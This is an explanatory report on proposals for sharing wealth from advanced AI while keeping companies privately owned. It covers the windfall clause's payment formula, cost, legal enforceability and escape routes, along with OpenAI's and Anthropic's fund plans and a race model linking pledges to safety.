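# Windfall clauses, profit caps and public equity funds: sharing AI wealth within private ownership

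## What would it mean to share AI wealth while keeping private ownership?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most or all of the work people do. If private companies build it, a large part of the world's income could go to the people who own those companies. Several proposals would spread some of that wealth more widely while leaving most of the companies in private hands:

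- A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large relative to the world economy.
- OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used to have a capped-profit structure, in which investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in and the rest went to a nonprofit.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a national equity fund, which would tax large companies in their own shares, tax land in cash, and distribute the proceeds to adult citizens.
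- Altman also suggested universal basic compute, an equal allotment to everyone of AI computing capacity, to use, sell or give away.
- OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in 2026: a pool of shares and other assets that a public body would hold for the population and that could pay it dividends.

None of these calls for the state to take over the companies.

### Why AGI could move income from workers to owners

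A country's income goes partly to workers, as pay and benefits, and partly to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings, software and land. Economists call the workers' part the labor share. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the basic worry in *The Windfall Clause*. When a company automates a job, some of what it paid in wages can become profit. A small part of the population owns most capital, so a shift from wages to profits makes incomes more unequal if nothing else changes.

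How far this goes depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between automated and human labor. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, employers can swap one for the other, and the wage share falls. A technology that can do nearly any job makes the second case more likely.

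Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out the extreme version. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who joined an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His model assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough compute (computing capacity), and that compute keeps growing without limit. An employer will then pay a worker no more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. In the simplest case, where computers eventually take part in all kinds of work, total output approaches

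Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Wages add up to A × H, which stays fixed. Labor's share is H / (Q + H), which heads toward zero as Q grows. If H is 1 and Q rises from 1 to 99, labor's share drops from 50 percent to 1 percent, although total pay has not fallen at all.

Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If an efficient economy has nothing to gain from such a zone, the workers must already be producing at least that much outside it. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, since a zone that also needed land or energy would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Because the result covers only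 total wages, people in particular occupations could still lose income suddenly when AI learns their work. The case for sharing therefore depends on who receives the new income, not on mass poverty. Restrepo mentions two responses, a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and distributing its returns.

The zero is a long way off by Restrepo's own figures. He estimates that the economy's present compute is about 10²¹ operations per second. Several billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second each, perform roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸, which is at least thousands of times more. The result describes where the economy ends up if compute grows enormously, but not when it gets there.

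Labor's share of income has declined in the United States, but current statistics do not show that AI caused the decline. The share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. GDN Online, reporting the first estimate in August 2026, noted that the share had been falling for decades, partly because of weaker unions and globalization. A different measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

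Some writers doubt that the decline will go very far. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of output for at least 200 years, through several waves of automation. The Bureau's record low is still within that range. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share settles at about 40 percent if no new jobs for people appear as old ones go, and at about 60 percent if new tasks balance the automated ones. A lower share need not mean lower pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labor's share, though inequality would grow because so few people own much capital.

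These disagreements weaken any forecast more than they weaken the proposals. A windfall clause costs a company little or nothing unless it makes enormous profits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore base their case on a real chance of large and lasting job losses, without predicting them.

### From the common good principle to the windfall clause

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral norm called the "common good principle", which held that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could still profit under this principle. A company could adopt a "windfall clause" under which its shareholders kept all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it went to humanity,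 evenly or by some other universal moral rule. Bostrom thought this promise would cost a company almost nothing to make, because any given company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling. He suggested that states could make a similar promise about national income, and that governments might later write the principle into law and treaties.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group at the University of Oxford, turned this passage into a policy proposal. The centre opened in 2018 under Allan Dafoe, according to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the windfall project, presented it in June 2019 at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The full report, published in 2020, differs from Bostrom's sketch in two main ways. It measures profits against gross world product,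 the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that the threshold grows with the economy. Companies would also give away a rising fraction of very large profits, rather than everything above a ceiling as Bostrom suggested.

Many of the report's reasons would appeal to anyone who dislikes extreme inequality. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. People who lose their jobs to AI would have done nothing to deserve it. Poor countries might lose the chance to develop as others did, through cheap factory labor. Taxes in the countries where AI companies are based would mostly benefit those countries' citizens.

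Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, had further reasons to care about how AI wealth is shared. An early distribution of wealth might last. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that the shareholders of AI companies could gain outsized cultural and political power, and could keep it for a long time if one or a few companies came to dominate AI services worldwide. A chaotic transition might also do lasting damage. Fast economic change could break existing agreements and push governments into hasty laws, and payments to the people who lost out might relieve some of the pressure. O'Keefe added in the 2019 talk that a credible promise to share could show countries that they would gain more from cooperating than from racing to build AGI first.

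None of these reasons requires a windfall to be likely. The report calls it unlikely but not implausible, and a small chance of a permanent change matters a great deal to someone thinking about thousands of years. But the first longtermist reason is about power, and a windfall clause only transfers money. When asked about this in 2019, O'Keefe said the project dealt with the benefits of AGI and did not address who should control it, although collective control by humanity might well deserve study. Whether the benefits can be separated from control depends on what ownership consists of.

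### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Private property is one of several ways to decide who may use what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes three. Under common property, everyone may use a resource, as with a public park. Under collective property, the community decides how to use it, as with a military base. Under private property, a particular person, family or firm decides, and need not explain the decision to anyone. The owner of a steel factory may close it even if the town depends on it, and if the workers occupy the building, she can call the police. Real societies mix all three. A zoning rule, for instance, lets the community decide some of what private owners may do with their land.

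The legal scholar A. M. Honoré argued in the essay "Ownership" (1961) that owning something is not a single right. It is a collection of rights, duties and liabilities that usually go together, among them the right to manage the thing, the right to the income from it, and the right to its capital value, which includes the power to sell it. Lawyers and philosophers now speak of a "bundle of rights". For AI companies, four of them matter most:

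- *Income* is the right to receive what the asset earns.
- *Control* is the right to decide how it is used. In a company, shareholders exercise it mostly by voting for directors.
- *Sale* is the right to transfer the asset to someone else and keep the price.
- *Exclusion* is the right to keep others out. An AI company holds it over its data centers and its models, and a person with one share cannot walk in and use them.

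Suppose a company has 100 shares, each carrying one vote and an equal claim on profits. The founder has 60 shares and outside investors have 40. The company earns $1,000 a year and pays all of it out, $10 a share. To give the public $200 of this every year, the company could promise to donate a fifth of its profits. It could instead issue 25 new non-voting shares to a public fund, which would then hold 25 of 125 shares, or one fifth. Or the founder could give the fund 20 of her voting shares.

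| Arrangement | Public's yearly income | Public's votes | Founder's votes | Does the public hold something it could sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to donate a fifth of profits | $200 | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 | No |
| 25 new shares without votes | $200 | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Yes, if the fund's rules allow it |
| 20 of the founder's voting shares | $200 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Yes, if the fund's rules allow it |

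The public gets the same money under each arrangement. The founder can still outvote everyone else combined under the first two, but not under the third, where the fund can decide any vote on which she and the investors disagree. In every case, the company still decides who may use its computers. A grant of compute would be different because it would give people some use of the machines.

Not every theorist accepts the bundle picture. Some say the core of ownership is the right to exclude, and others say it is the owner's power to set the agenda for how a thing is used. On either of these views, a founder who gives away a fifth of the profits keeps her ownership intact, whereas on the bundle view she has given up part of it. The choice of view doesn't change the rows of the table, but it does affect whether "sharing ownership" is a fair name for a plan that transfers only income.

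### Presupposing, endorsing and entrenching

Critics sometimes say that such plans "accept" private ownership of AI. This claim can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

A proposal *presupposes* private ownership if it could not work without it. A windfall clause, for example, needs a company with profits to give away. Someone can support such a proposal without favoring private ownership, just as a lawyer can draft a will without thinking that inheritance is fair. O'Keefe and colleagues define "firm" broadly enough to include nations and universities, and say they concentrate on private companies partly because those companies lead AI development.

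A proposal *endorses* private ownership if its supporters argue that private ownership is good, or better than the alternatives. The windfall report is mixed on this. It supports public solutions alongside its own, but it also argues that the best charities spend money more effectively than governments do. That argument favors charity over taxation, but it doesn't amount to a defense of private ownership of AGI.

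A proposal *entrenches* private ownership if adopting it would make ownership harder to change later. This depends on the proposal's effects, whatever its supporters intend. People who dislike private ownership might entrench it with a plan that calms public anger, and people who favor it might weaken it, for example by building up a public fund that later buys voting shares. Showing entrenchment would require comparing what happens under the plan with what would probably have happened without it.

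Critics who make the charge of entrenchment often also use the word "naturalize", which means to present something that people made and could change as if it were a fact of nature. The British cultural theorist Mark Fisher (2009), in *Capitalist Realism*, argued that an ideological position fully succeeds only once people take it for a fact rather than a value they could reject. Fisher wrote that anyone who wants to change society therefore has to show that what looks necessary and inevitable is neither.

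Naturalizing an arrangement can entrench it by limiting what people think is possible. A contract can also entrench it by binding a future government, and voters who depend on a company's dividends may not want to change the arrangement, even if they know the law could be different.

For each proposal, then, we need to find out which ownership rights it would transfer and to whom, and whether adopting it would make later changes in the ownership of AI harder, easier, or neither.

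## What would the windfall clause require a company to pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause as a contract between the company that promises to pay, called the signatory, and a separate organization, called the distributor, that receives the money and either spends it or passes it on. The company signs long before it expects to owe anything. If it then earns windfall profits, the distributor has a legal right to its share of them.

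The amount a company owes each year depends on its profits before income tax, divided by gross world product for the same year. Those profits would include its subsidiaries' profits, and an outside body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for gross world product. In a short conference version of the report, O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profits that no firm could earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. But the formula uses only the size of the profits, not their source, so a signatory would owe the same amount whether it made its money from AI or from oil.

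In the 2020 report's version of the clause, a company starts to owe small amounts when its profits pass 0.1 percent of gross world product. Large payments start at 1 percent, which the report uses as a rough threshold for a windfall. If the world produces $120 trillion in a year, those levels are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion.

### Six requirements for the formula

O'Keefe and colleagues list six properties that a good payment formula should have:

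- *Transparency.* Outsiders should find it easy to work out what a company owes and whether it has paid. Courts are also more likely to enforce clear terms.
- *Scale-sensitivity.* The amount should keep pace with the world economy, which is why the formula uses gross world product.
- *Adequacy.* The payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems behind the proposal, such as unemployment and inequality.
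- *Pre-windfall commitment.* A company should pay a little before it earns a windfall. This gives both sides practice while the stakes are low, and a company that has already paid will find it harder to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.
- *Incentive alignment.* A company should always keep more money if it earns more. The total it owes should also rise smoothly, since a sudden jump would give it a reason to hold its profits just below that point.
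- *Competitiveness.* Signatories should have enough left to invest and keep up with rivals that did not sign.

Some of these goals conflict. Higher payments do more good but leave less to invest, and early payments make it harder to persuade companies to sign. *The Windfall Clause* presents its rates as a proof of concept and says the best formula might be very different.

### The rates and what they add up to

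The illustrative formula works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Part of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If p is the company's profits as a percentage of gross world product, the total payment, also as a percentage of gross world product, is:

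- 0, if p is at most 0.1
- 0.01 × (p − 0.1), if p is between 0.1 and 1
- 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1), if p is between 1 and 10
- 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10), if p is above 10

A company whose profits equal 2 percent of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percent. It would owe 1 percent of the next 0.9 percent, which is 0.009 percent of gross world product, and 20 percent of the remaining 1 percent, which is 0.2 percent. The total is 0.209 percent of gross world product, or about 10 percent of the company's profits.

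With profits of 10 percent of gross world product, the company would owe 0.009 plus 20 percent of 9, or 1.809 percent of gross world product. That is about 18 percent of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company's profits exceeding 10 percent of gross world product. Even with a high profit margin of 20 percent, a company would need sales equal to half of gross world product to reach that level.

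A company would always owe less than half of its profits under the formula. The most it could owe is 46.809 percent (1.809 plus half of 90), which would leave it with about 53 percent. It would owe that much only if it earned 100 percent of gross world product, which is impossible because nobody else would then have any income.

*The Windfall Clause* bases its rates on ones companies already know. The 1 percent rate is about the share of profits that typical Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, give to charity. The 20 percent rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate, and the company would still have to pay its taxes, so the paper compares the clause to a second layer of taxation. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of gross world product, and it would have owed nothing. The paper found only one company above 0.1 percent, the Saudi state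 oil company Saudi Aramco, and none in history above 1 percent.

To put the formula into dollars, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060. They took gross world product in that year to be $268 trillion, based on estimates from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Both figures are in 2010 dollars. The company would owe:

- nothing on its first $268 billion
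- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20 percent of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profits.

This result depends heavily on the forecast. The paper acknowledges that advanced AI might make the world economy larger than the OECD expected, but keeps the OECD's number for simplicity. If AI instead doubled gross world product to $536 trillion, a $5 trillion profit would be only 0.93 percent of it, too low for the 20 percent rate. The company would then owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. The same profit can therefore require a much smaller payment if AI has made the whole world economy grow than if a single company has pulled ahead.

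The total owed also depends on how many companies share the profits, because the brackets apply to each company separately. One company with profits of 5 percent of gross world product would owe 0.809 percent of gross world product. Five companies with profits of 1 percent each would together owe 0.045 percent, about an eighteenth as much. The formula therefore raises the most when a single company dominates the market. If half a dozen AI companies split the market and all did extremely well, their shareholders could become very rich while the clause raised little.

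Different designs could avoid some of these problems. The authors think it especially promising to base payments on a company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without upsetting shareholders. But the company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit. A company could also hand over new non-voting shares instead of cash, for example through bonds that convert into shares only once it earns a windfall.

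### What the promise would cost on the day of signing

A company that signs the clause takes on a small chance of owing a very large sum decades later. To estimate what that obligation would be worth in 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues returned to the 2060 example. They assumed that the company had a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion and would otherwise never owe anything. If it succeeded, it would owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onward, forever. They discounted future payments at 10 percent a year, roughly what it costs internet software companies to raise money. Discounting makes a later payment count for less, since the company can invest the money in the meantime.

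The authors multiplied each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The payment for 2060 is 41 years away, and 0.9 to the power of 41 is about 0.0133, so $488.12 billion counts as only $6.5 billion. Each later payment counts for 10 percent less than the one before it, and together they come to $64.9 billion. With a 1 percent chance of having to pay, the expected cost is

0.01 × $488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ / 0.1) = $649 million.

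The usual way to discount at 10 percent is to divide by 1.1 for each year, because a dollar invested at 10 percent grows to $1.10. Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a discount rate of about 11.1 percent. The difference is small for one year but adds up over 41. Dividing by 1.1 gives

0.01 × $488.12 billion × (11 / 1.1⁴¹) = $1.08 billion,

which is about two thirds more than the published figure.

O'Keefe and colleagues compared their estimate with the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, which gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars. They concluded that the clause would cost about 60 percent more than that. With the usual discounting it would cost about 2.6 times as much. The comparison makes the clause look too expensive, because Gilead gave its $414 million in a single year, while the estimate covers every payment the signatory would ever make.

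The cost estimate depends much more on the odds of success and the date payments start than on the method of discounting. With a 10 percent chance of success instead of 1 percent, the cost would be $10.8 billion. If the same payments started 10 years after signing rather than 41, the cost would be about $20.7 billion even with a 1 percent chance. So the 2019 estimate is a poor guide to what a leading AI company would give up by signing now.

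O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise can cost shareholders little and still do much good, because shareholders and the public should weigh the future differently. A shareholder has good reason to discount a bill that arrives in 2060, but if a few people gained lasting control over most of the world's wealth, it would be just as bad in 2060 as it would be today. Without discounting, a 1 percent chance of receiving $488 billion a year is worth $4.9 billion for each year of payments. They also think the promise could reassure people who fear losing their jobs to AI, even if no windfall ever arrives. That seems less certain, because people would have to know about the clause and trust it.

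### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors, which could also exist side by side.

A *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would give grants to the projects that improve human welfare most per dollar. Experts from different countries, in fields such as public health and economics, would run it, and the rules could stop them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, so the fund's charter could give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

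A *Windfall Trust* would hold the money in equal shares for everyone alive, or perhaps every adult. It could pay the money out or invest it for later. People could enforce the trustees' legal duties as they can with an ordinary trust. Several trusts in different countries would make it harder for any one government to seize everything. The trust might also offer to buy the company or its assets, perhaps with the consent of a majority of its beneficiaries. The proposal presents this as an advantage for investors, who would get some of the money back. But a buyout would also move control of the company, or of its AI, to a body that holds it for the public.

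An *AI for Good Fund* would use AI to work toward the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets on issues such as poverty, hunger and health. Each team, called a "pod", would work in one field, such as health sciences or infrastructure. An oversight body would decide which pods to fund, merge or close, and its board could include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

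The trust would let people decide what to do with their money, whereas the other two would leave most decisions to experts. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that cash alone is the best use of a windfall. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that preventing malaria and treating intestinal worms did more good per dollar than giving people cash. Cash also does little to fund public goods, such as basic research, that benefit everyone but that few people would buy. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a universal basic income could be part of the plan but should not be all of it.

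The clause's illustrative rates could pay for a great deal of foreign aid, but they could not support a world in which most people have lost their jobs. If there are 10 billion people in 2060, an equal split of $488 billion would give each of them about $49 a year, which would not replace anyone's wages in a rich country. If the money went only to the poorest billion, each would get $488, which could change a very poor person's life. Even a company with profits of 10 percent of gross world product would owe only about $485 for each of the 10 billion people.

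### Why the money would go to the whole world

National taxes would mostly help the countries where AI companies are based. Other countries would have to find a way to tax a foreign company, and O'Keefe and colleagues expected that some would fail. A company that makes a voluntary promise can give the money to people anywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that governments would soon agree to tax AI profits and share the proceeds worldwide, so they saw a private contract as more realistic.

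*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* admits that taxes have an important advantage, because an elected government usually has a better claim than a private fund to decide how to spend a fortune. The paper says everyone should have some say in how a distributor spends the windfall, and suggests electing some of its managers, involving international organizations, or letting individuals challenge its decisions in court. It doesn't explain how billions of people would agree on priorities. If a government turned out to spend the money better than charities, a distributor could pay that government.

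Under one tentative proposal, a suitable tax could replace the clause so that a company would not have to pay twice. A well-designed global tax would qualify, but not a badly designed national one. Because it is hard to define in advance which taxes should qualify, an independent body might have to judge each case.

Even a global fund has to decide how to divide the money between countries. If it split $488 billion equally among 200 states, each would get $2.44 billion, which is $24,400 per person in a country of 100,000 people but only $2.44 per person in a country of a billion. Giving every person an equal amount avoids this disparity, but it sends money to rich people who don't need it. Spending only where it does the most good would leave out most people in rich countries, who might then oppose the scheme. One proposed compromise is to guarantee every country some money, possibly in proportion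 to its population.

There is a strong case for global recipients if the goal is to help the people who need the money most, but a weaker one if the goal is to prevent unrest in the countries where AI companies are based, because voters there could see most of the money go abroad.

### Has any company signed?

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause as of December 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues still call it a policy proposal on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website and name no signatory. OpenAI helped fund their 2020 report.

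An organization called the Windfall Trust now works on the same problem. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, an introduction to a talk by the organization's founding researcher, Anna Yelizarova, describes a trust that would manage windfall payments for all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the lowest incomes. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova also argues for a global system of dividends from AI wealth. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the aim as a social safety net that everyone in the world could use.

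The Windfall Trust's recent work is mostly research and advice for governments, and none of the work described here commits a company to give away future profits. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the organization a "policy accelerator". Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a guide for policymakers who want to prepare for economic disruption, and its *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1* announced a newsletter on AI and the economy. In July 2026 it held a two-day workshop in Washington with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. According to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations considered two very different futures and looked for steps worth taking in 2026 in either case. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* includes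 a Windfall Trust project on national working groups.

AI companies and their foundations have started to give money on other terms. The American Bazaar reported that in May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to one such program. The foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes three uses for the program: measuring AI's effects on the economy, helping workers through the disruption, and finding ways to share the gains.

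Anthropic's plan is closer to the version of the clause that uses shares. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes a stock market filing from eight days later, in which the company reported that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares. The board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, starting from the initial public offering price. Three such steps would require a share price about 3.4 times the offering price and could bring the fund to roughly 11 percent.

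Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). At that value, 5 percent of the company is worth about $75 billion. The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

Anthropic's fund received its shares without waiting for a windfall, whereas a company that signed the illustrative clause might never earn one and so never pay. But the clause would give an independent distributor a contractual right to the money, while Anthropic owns its fund. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who saw the October announcement as more a statement of intentions than an act. Until Anthropic's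 board approves a governance structure for the fund, it decides where the money goes, and it has no obligation to add more shares however high the price rises.

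## Why would a company sign, and could it escape?

Directors manage money that belongs to shareholders, so a company can sign a windfall clause only if the law lets its directors promise to give that money away. O'Keefe and colleagues studied this question mainly for Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated, and concluded that directors there are legally allowed to sign.

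### Why directors may lawfully sign

Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule: they defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith and have no personal stake in it, even if it turns out badly. Directors may give company money to charity if they believe this helps the company, and the benefit can be as vague as goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable in size. As a guide, the courts look at the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income. In the one Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, one side valued a museum donation at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. The court allowed the donation without deciding which figure was right.

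Under the illustrative formula, a company would owe more than 10 percent of its profits once they passed about 1.9 percent of gross world product. The report argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, which is small because such profits are unlikely and any payment would be far off. Stock options work in a similar way. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later made him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, so $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for running it, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

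Shareholders would also generally have only three years from the signing to sue, and later payments would not restart that period. If a company signed decades before its windfall, it would probably be too late for shareholders to challenge the clause by the time the company owed anything.

This argument is weakest for the companies most likely to earn a windfall, because their directors could not claim that the expected cost is small. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

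Some AI companies now give their directors more freedom than the 2020 analysis assumed. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, commits the company to developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires the directors of such companies to balance their stated purpose against shareholders' financial interests. English law is also permissive. John Bridge, then a law student, concluded in *England & Wales & Windfalls* that signing would breach a director's duties only if no reasonable director could have thought it good for the company.

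### What a company would gain

The report's commercial case for signing is mostly about reputation. Customers may prefer a company that has promised to share its profits, and governments may be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it. Recruitment may matter more, because few people can do leading AI research and some of them care how their employer behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. The company would get these benefits as soon as it signed, but would owe money only if it later made windfall profits.

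This evidence is about social responsibility in general, and much of it is correlational. Successful companies can afford to be generous, so generosity may be a result of success as well as a cause. A promise about profits that may never arrive might also impress employees less than money a company gives away now.

Signing could also put off investors, who might prefer a rival that keeps all its profits. The report's best answer is to pay the distributor in non-voting shares. The company could then raise money by selling new shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the distributor's. O'Keefe and colleagues are not sure this would be enough, and say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

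### Subsidiaries, dividends and asset sales

A company that signed would have a strong reason to look for a way out once it owed hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways it might try to escape.

A company could try to escape by booking its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed. To prevent this, the contract could bind the parent company and add up the profits of every company in the group, wherever they earned them, so that splitting profits among subsidiaries would not lower the total.

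A company could pay its profits to shareholders as dividends before the distributor got its share. But companies may pay dividends only out of their surplus, which is what remains after accounting for debts, and a binding windfall obligation is a debt. This safeguard fails if the promise is not legally binding when the payment falls due.

A company could also sell its AI to one that had not signed. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two thirds, leaving $1 trillion for shareholders. (The two thirds comes from the report's example. The illustrative formula always takes less than half.) A buyer offers $2 trillion, twice what shareholders would get by keeping the AI. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes two thirds of that too and leaves them about $0.67 trillion. They gain only if the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, in which case the distributor also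 gets more.

The answer works only if the sale price reflects what the AI is worth. Bridge gives a counterexample in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. A major shareholder believes that one unit of the company has an 80 percent chance of producing a windfall, but few others know or agree. The shareholder pushes the company to sell the unit to a buyer that has not signed the clause. The buyer pays in its own shares, which the seller distributes to its shareholders. The price is low because the market doesn't expect a windfall, so the clause takes little or nothing. The shareholders still own part of the unit through the buyer and will profit if the windfall comes.

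To undo the sale in an English court, the distributor would have to show that the unit was already valuable enough to trigger the clause and that both companies had acted in bad faith. The contract could make such a sale harder, for example by requiring the company to warn the distributor before transferring any AI technology.

### Could the distributor win in court?

Even a well-drafted contract needs someone to enforce it. In *Jan Leike* (2022), O'Keefe, posting as Cullen, published a critique that the AI safety researcher Jan Leike had written two years earlier. Leike imagined a signatory with $11 trillion in annual profits. He argued that the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. The clause's drafters must work before any windfall exists, on a far smaller budget. If they spent $10 million, the company could outspend them by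 a million to one.

Leike found no legal dispute that came close to this. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners who had almost no money. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years and the company reportedly spent several million, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

Leike admitted that his numbers were made up, and the $10 trillion payment is more than a company would owe under the illustrative formula. If gross world product were $268 trillion, a company with an $11 trillion profit would owe about $1.7 trillion. It could still justify spending an enormous amount on looking for loopholes to avoid a payment of that size.

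The replies mostly question whether the distributor would be so badly outmatched:

- Richard Ngo pointed out that the recipients would also have trillions of dollars at stake, and so a reason to spend heavily if they could raise the money.
- Brad West argued that extra legal spending eventually stops helping. Once both sides have excellent lawyers, the result depends more on the evidence and the judge.
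- Paolo Bova expected other rich companies and states to exist in a world with such profits, and thought some of them might help to enforce the clause, though he was very uncertain.
- O'Keefe wanted the contract to make the company pay the distributor's legal fees. He also suggested turning the right to the payments into a security, a financial asset that investors can trade.

These replies are strongest when a payment is already due, the company's accounts show the profits, and the distributor can borrow against its claim. They do not help if the company has become powerful enough to defy the courts. They also help less if the company breaks the contract early, which is Bridge's concern. An English court would then have to estimate the distributor's loss, and a judge who considered a windfall remote and speculative might award almost nothing, so the company could lose less money by breaking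 the contract than by keeping it.

Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts, chosen in advance, estimate the loss. The company could also promise a unique class of shares, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that money can't replace. He thinks these changes would help but would not stop a determined company, and he advises signatories to look for a better legal system than England's. He also recommends getting a barrister's opinion, since he might have missed something.

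### Could sharing the prize make an AI race safer?

A company might also sign because it wants its rivals to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model of a race. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The company with the highest score wins the race.

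A disaster gives everyone a payoff of 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the companies' "enmity". If e is 0.5, a company thinks a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win only by cutting its own level below 0.25, which gives it an expected payoff of just under 0.25. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.5, or 0.25, so it has no reason to cut corners. But if the leader were any more careful, the rival would gain by overtaking it. The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

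A windfall clause makes losing less bad. The winner gives away a fixed part of the prize, and both companies put some value on the donations. Bova and colleagues measure this with "donation enmity". If it is 0.4, a company thinks that donating the whole prize is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, so the donation is worth 0.6 to it. The equations then give these results for a lead of 0.25:

| Part of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
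|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 62.5% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both companies do better with any of these pledges than with none, because the lower risk of a disaster destroying the prize is worth more to them than the share they give up.

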